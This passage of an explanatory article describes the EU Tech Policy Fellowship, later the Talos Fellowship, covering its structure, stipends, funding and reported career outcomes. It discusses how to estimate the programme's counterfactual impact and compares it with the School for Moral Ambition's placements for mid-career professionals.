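The ministry scores highest by a small margin. If the graduate raises the weight of influence to 50% and lowers the weight of the chance of getting in to 20%, the assistant's job comes first, with 6.6 against 6.2. Adding up the scores can also mislead, because even with no chance of becoming an assistant, the graduate would still give that job 5.2 points under the original weights, more than the traineeship. The model is most useful for finding out which guesses the choice depends on, so that the graduate can ask someone in Brussels about them. Since the graduate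 can apply for all three, the totals are better for deciding where to put the most effort than for ruling anything out.

The course received 85 applications, and about 70 people took part. Of the 27 who answered a survey at the end, 14 reported short-term changes to their career plans, and 16 said the course had changed their long-term plans or how they thought about them. The average number of jobs they were considering applying for rose from 1.3 to 2.1. Respondents especially liked the guest speakers, but disagreed about the value of writing a theory of change and comparing the impact of different options.

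Jacobs and colleagues admitted that the survey missed people who dropped out, and that they themselves wanted the course to look successful. The 14 people who changed their plans were about half of respondents but only a fifth of all participants, and some might have done so without the course. The organisers hoped to check participants' LinkedIn profiles six months later and interview some of them. This would have been a better test, because people who change their plans may still not get a job in policy.

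## How did his fellowship prepare people for these jobs, and did it work?

The EU Tech Policy Fellowship taught people the basics of AI policy and introduced them to Brussels. It then either paid for several months at a think tank or helped them apply for jobs. Its successor, the Talos Fellowship, reports that 70% of former fellows have gone on to work on AI policy or safety, but it is much less clear how many would have done so anyway.

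### From application to placement

In 2022 Training for Good asked applicants to fill in a form, complete a test task of one to two hours, and interview with both the charity and the host organisation. For 2023 it added a round of shorter tests and a personality test, and selection took from December to early March.

Successful applicants first joined an online study group on AI safety, cybersecurity and how EU policy works, according to Training for Good's update from late 2022. Each week they spent about four hours reading and an hour discussing the material. Guest lecturers came from EU organisations and from research groups such as GovAI, which studies how to govern AI.

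Fellows then met in Brussels for workshops, talks and networking. The first cohort spent one week there. The 2023 plan had two weeks, one in June to learn how Brussels works and set personal goals, and one in September to write a policy proposal based on the reading. Israel Mason-Williams attended a later summit, after the programme had become the Talos Fellowship. Mason-Williams's *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* describes talks by people from the AI Office and workshops on pitching a new policy. The week ended with drinks on Place du Luxembourg, the square outside the European Parliament.

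After Brussels, fellows took one of two tracks. On the placement track, they worked full-time for a host such as the Centre for European Policy Studies. The host gave them at least one defined task and included them in team meetings. On the other track, they spent a month applying for policy jobs, with career workshops, interview practice, feedback on their CVs and advice from people already in policy.

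The programme grew longer and the stipends rose. These are the plans that Training for Good announced for 2022 and 2023, and that van Putten and Training for Good announced for the cohort starting in January 2024:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | About 5 months | Up to 8 months | 7 months |
| Study group | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Time in Brussels | 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 days |
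| Placement | About 3 months | About 5 months | 4–6 months |
| Monthly stipend | €1,250–1,750 | €1,750–2,250 | Up to €2,250 |

A fellow on a placement could therefore receive at most about €7,000 over four months in 2022 and €13,500 over six months in 2023. Fellows on the job application track could get a stipend for only one month in those years. One month is short for a job search in Brussels, where even a Blue Book application takes about six months.

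### Why Training for Good paid for placements

Training for Good thought many good candidates never applied for technology policy jobs because they lacked a network, confidence or skill at writing applications. A placement could help with all three, and would also give them career capital, meaning experience and contacts that make later jobs easier to get. It also let them find out whether they liked the work. The charity wanted to reach people near graduation because a change then could affect the rest of their careers.

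The fellowship's stipends were for people who could not otherwise afford to try. Van Putten made a broader argument in his forum comment about people from poorer families, where he was discussing the pay of people who run effective altruism groups. He wrote that decent wages, or stipends to ease a change of career, could widen the pool of applicants, and he expected this to bring in more talent, make the movement less elitist and add new ways of thinking. The argument also fits the fellowship's stipends, though they were modest. The 2022 range is close to what the Commission pays its trainees today, and a fellow with no savings would still have had to find work soon after the placement ended.

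In its late 2022 update, Training for Good also gave practical reasons for concentrating on fellowships. Placing people directly in a job gave them fewer chances to drop out than career planning did. The charity expected to know within about six months whether a fellowship was working, because it could see who got a full-time job. It also believed that running a fellowship took more skill at choosing people and arranging partnerships than expertise in the career itself.

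### The first results

Twelve people started the fellowship in 2022. Later that year, six were on placements at think tanks, four had received help with job applications, and two were putting their training to use elsewhere, one of them while finishing a PhD at Stanford. But the update that gives these figures also states twice that the charity had placed seven fellows, and does not explain the difference. One fellow may have left a placement early, or someone may have miscounted.

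Fellows gave an average of 4.9 out of 5 when asked whether they would recommend the programme. They answered after the study group and the Brussels week, so the score is weak evidence about the placements and no evidence about jobs.

Charity Entrepreneurship reported 13 placements in its profile *Training for Good*, updated around the time applications for 2024 opened. By then, former fellows were working at The Future Society, the Centre for European Policy Studies and the International Center for Future Generations. Others were advising MEPs and "key institutions" on the AI Act. One had co-founded an AI think tank that worked with the United Nations and written an article for *The Economist* with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry.

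These are good jobs for people who want to influence AI policy, and some fellows reached them quickly. But the profile does not give the number of fellows in full-time work, so readers can't tell whether Training for Good met its 2023 target of four to eight. The number of placements is a weaker measure of success than whether anyone employed the fellows after the funding ended, because the charity arranged and paid for the placements itself.

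The first round was fairly cheap. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce large-scale risks, gave $69,000 for about ten trainees, according to Longterm Wiki's *EU Tech Policy Fellowship with ~10 trainees*. Stipends for six four-month placements and four one-month job searches would have cost €49,000 at the highest usual rate. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, later recommended a grant of $461,069 for two more cohorts and the charity's general costs.

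### The Talos Fellowship

The programme still exists, now as the Talos Fellowship. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, David Conrad, who was Talos's talent lead, describes the fellowship as "formerly the EU Tech Policy Fellowship" and Talos Network as "formerly Training for Good". He says Training for Good split into two organisations, Talos for AI policy and Tarbell for journalism. The new name was in use by September 2024, when Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2024) advertised the fellowship.

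Crosson ran Talos as interim director before leaving to focus on Tarbell. Conrad's list of the team does not include Van Putten. He had helped design the programme and was still recruiting for it in September 2023, but the people who took over deserve at least as much credit for Talos's later results.

By the time of Conrad's appeal, 66 people had completed the fellowship. In November 2025 Talos Network reported that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) had moved into jobs that contributed directly to AI policy and safety. Their employers included the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute, the OECD, the Centre for European Policy Studies and national parliaments. Talos also said that it had ranked second in the world as a source of AI policy talent in a 2025 survey of AI safety organisations by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

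The fellowship's design has changed little. Fellows take an eight-week course, spend a week in Brussels and may then go on a paid placement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* introduces three fellows. One had worked on resilience to misinformation, another came from economics and public policy, and the third had a technical background in machine learning. Talos paid for their placements.

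The fellowship now costs far more to run. Talos planned a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and aims to train about 50 fellows a year. That is about €50,000 per fellow, or about €71,000 for each fellow who gets a relevant job, if the 70% rate holds. Both figures are too high for the fellowship alone, because the budget also covers a new programme for senior professionals and an alumni network. Talos estimates that one more six-month junior placement would cost €20,000.

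Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Talos sees this as a problem in Europe, because some government bodies can't or won't accept staff funded by a single American donor. It set out to raise €200,000 from other donors, mainly for placements in government. Smaller appeals have had mixed success. Conrad's appeal raised nothing, while the Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) announced a grant of $129,000 in July.

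### How many careers did it change?

The fellowship's 70% success rate is partly due to its choosing people who were already likely to succeed. They had degrees, cared about AI policy and had passed several rounds of tests. Some would have found similar jobs without any help.

Training for Good knew this, and planned to count career changes, ask fellows for examples of impact, and then estimate its counterfactual impact. For each fellow, it would take the expected impact of their career, subtract the impact they would have had without the fellowship, and multiply the result by the share of the change due to Training for Good.

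In an invented example, a full career in AI policy is worth 100 points. Anna was already applying for jobs in Brussels and would have got one a year or two later. Marek was about to join a consulting firm. Both now work on AI policy, and both give half the credit to other people, such as a professor who encouraged them.

| | With the fellowship | Without it | Difference | Charity's share | Impact |
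|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 80 | 20 | 50% | **10** |
| Marek | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50% | **45** |

Now suppose a cohort of ten has five people like Anna, two like Marek and three whose careers don't change. The charity can truthfully report that 70% of its fellows work in AI policy, but by its own measure it has produced 140 points, the equivalent of 1.4 careers rather than seven.

The "without it" column matters most and is the hardest to fill in, because fellows have to guess what they would have done without the fellowship, and they may feel grateful to the people asking. The charity's share also needs care. It stops the charity and the professor from both claiming full credit for Marek's career. But if the professor would have encouraged him anyway, and he would still have gone into consulting without the fellowship, then a donor who paid for his fellowship did buy the full 90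 points.

Training for Good planned an external review of its estimates for the second half of 2023 and intended to publish it by default. Charity Entrepreneurship's profile said the review would take place in October 2023 and assess the fellowship's counterfactual impact on fellows' careers. No such review has turned up. Talos does not cite one in its November 2025 appeal, where it relies on the 80,000 Hours survey as independent confirmation of its success. The survey is useful evidence that employers rate Talos's fellows highly, but it can't show what those fellows would have done without the fellowship.

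Talos could estimate the fellowship's effect fairly simply by checking how many applicants who reached the final interview but narrowly missed a place now work in AI policy. If 50% of them do, against 70% of fellows, the fellowship probably made the difference for about one fellow in five. The groups would be small and not perfectly matched, but the comparison would be much more informative than the 70% figure alone.

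### Would someone else have done the job just as well?

Even Marek's 90 points may be too high. If he had not taken his job, the employer would have hired someone else, who might have been nearly as good. A reader commenting on Talos's appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe "than the counterfactual hire".

The comments on Joris's post about his week in Brussels include a longer argument about replaceability, though it is about jobs in animal welfare, not AI. Vasco Grilo, who took part in the same programme, guessed that a typical job at a top-rated animal charity does more good than a typical job as an MEP's assistant, and that a typical Commission job does less good than either. He thought most people at the Commission would do far more good by donating a tenth of their income to a charity that helps shrimp than through their jobs.

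Lauren Mee of Animal Advocacy Careers disagreed. She argued that people in most charity jobs are easier to replace than an MEP's assistant, so someone who takes a charity job often adds little beyond what the next best candidate would have added. She also pointed out that many participants had tried and failed to get charity jobs, so it was fairer to compare a policy job with no role in the movement.

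Grilo answered that he had already assumed the person suited the job when he made his guesses. He added that participants could also earn more in another field and donate the money. He said it was hard to be confident without detailed estimates of what policy jobs achieve, and neither of them had such estimates.

Mee's reply holds for AI policy only if few good candidates want the jobs. That seems plausible for a job as assistant to an MEP who has just taken on an AI law, but less so for one at a well-known think tank with many applicants.

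Funded placements are a partial exception. If a think tank could not have paid for another researcher, the fellow hasn't taken anyone's job there. The fellow may still have taken another applicant's place on the programme, but the host gains a worker either way. Talos reports that many hosts have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022 and regard the programme as their best source of full-time staff. Hosts don't have to pay for fellows, so the permanent hires are more convincing evidence than the repeat placements.

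### Placements for people in mid-career

Van Putten still uses placements in his work at The School for Moral Ambition, but for people later in their careers. In his April 2026 article, he described a seven-month programme with one month of training and six months at a campaign group, think tank or other non-profit. Fellows typically have at least five years' experience. He stressed that they are not interns, citing a former management consultant who joins an organisation lobbying to reform EU farm policy. The School was offering more than 20 places in 2026 across its three European programmes, on food, tobacco and tax.

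Training for Good had aimed at almost the opposite group, people in the first five years of their careers, although it also accepted older professionals who were changing direction.

The School for Moral Ambition pays its fellows for similar reasons. *The Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained* lists three obstacles for people who want to change careers: paying the rent while they retrain, building credibility in a new field, and finding the right job before they know the field well. But its fellows in Belgium receive €4,000 a month before tax, according to *Moral Ambition Fellowships*, while EU Tech Policy fellows got up to €2,250.

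Experienced lawyers and consultants are probably more like Marek than Anna in the invented example. Most would stay where they are without a fellowship, so each successful move makes a bigger difference. They also bring skills that a host can use immediately. But they have more to lose if no job follows, and the School warns that it can't guarantee one.

Van Putten reports that most of the first European cohort, which finished in early 2025, have stayed in the field, and that several took permanent jobs with their hosts. Two fellows co-founded an organisation called The Protein Project, according to The School for Moral Ambition's *Who's Writing From the Field*. As with Talos, these results come from the organisation that runs the programme, and there is no comparison group.

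Talos has also shifted toward experienced people, announcing a Policy Leaders Programme for 2026 that requires at least ten years' experience, after its hosts said senior staff were hard to find. A 12-month senior placement costs €50,000, only about a quarter more per month than a junior one. Talos says it doesn't yet know whether experienced fellows achieve more, or achieve it sooner.

The School does not appear to offer an AI placement yet, although AI is one of its causes. On its fellowship page, the School notes that Europe has less than 7% of the world's computing power, against 74% for the United States, but its answers to applicants there mention placements only in food, tobacco and tax. Applications for the next round open in spring 2027, and the School may have added AI by then.

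Van Putten may have explained the School's choice of causes in his April 2026 interview with The Existential Hope Podcast. The programme notes list a "Triple-S framework" for choosing problems, presumably the School's test of whether a problem is "sizable, solvable, and sorely overlooked". They also include the question of whether moral ambition is only for the privileged, which is close to his earlier point about stipends. The podcast promised a full transcript in the notes, but none has been found.

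This does not mean that he has lost interest in AI policy. Talos already runs the programme he helped to start, and a second AI fellowship in Brussels might compete with it for hosts. The Centre for European Policy Studies and the European Policy Centre, for instance, take fellows from both organisations. For now, Talos is the first place to look for the kind of AI placement he used to offer.
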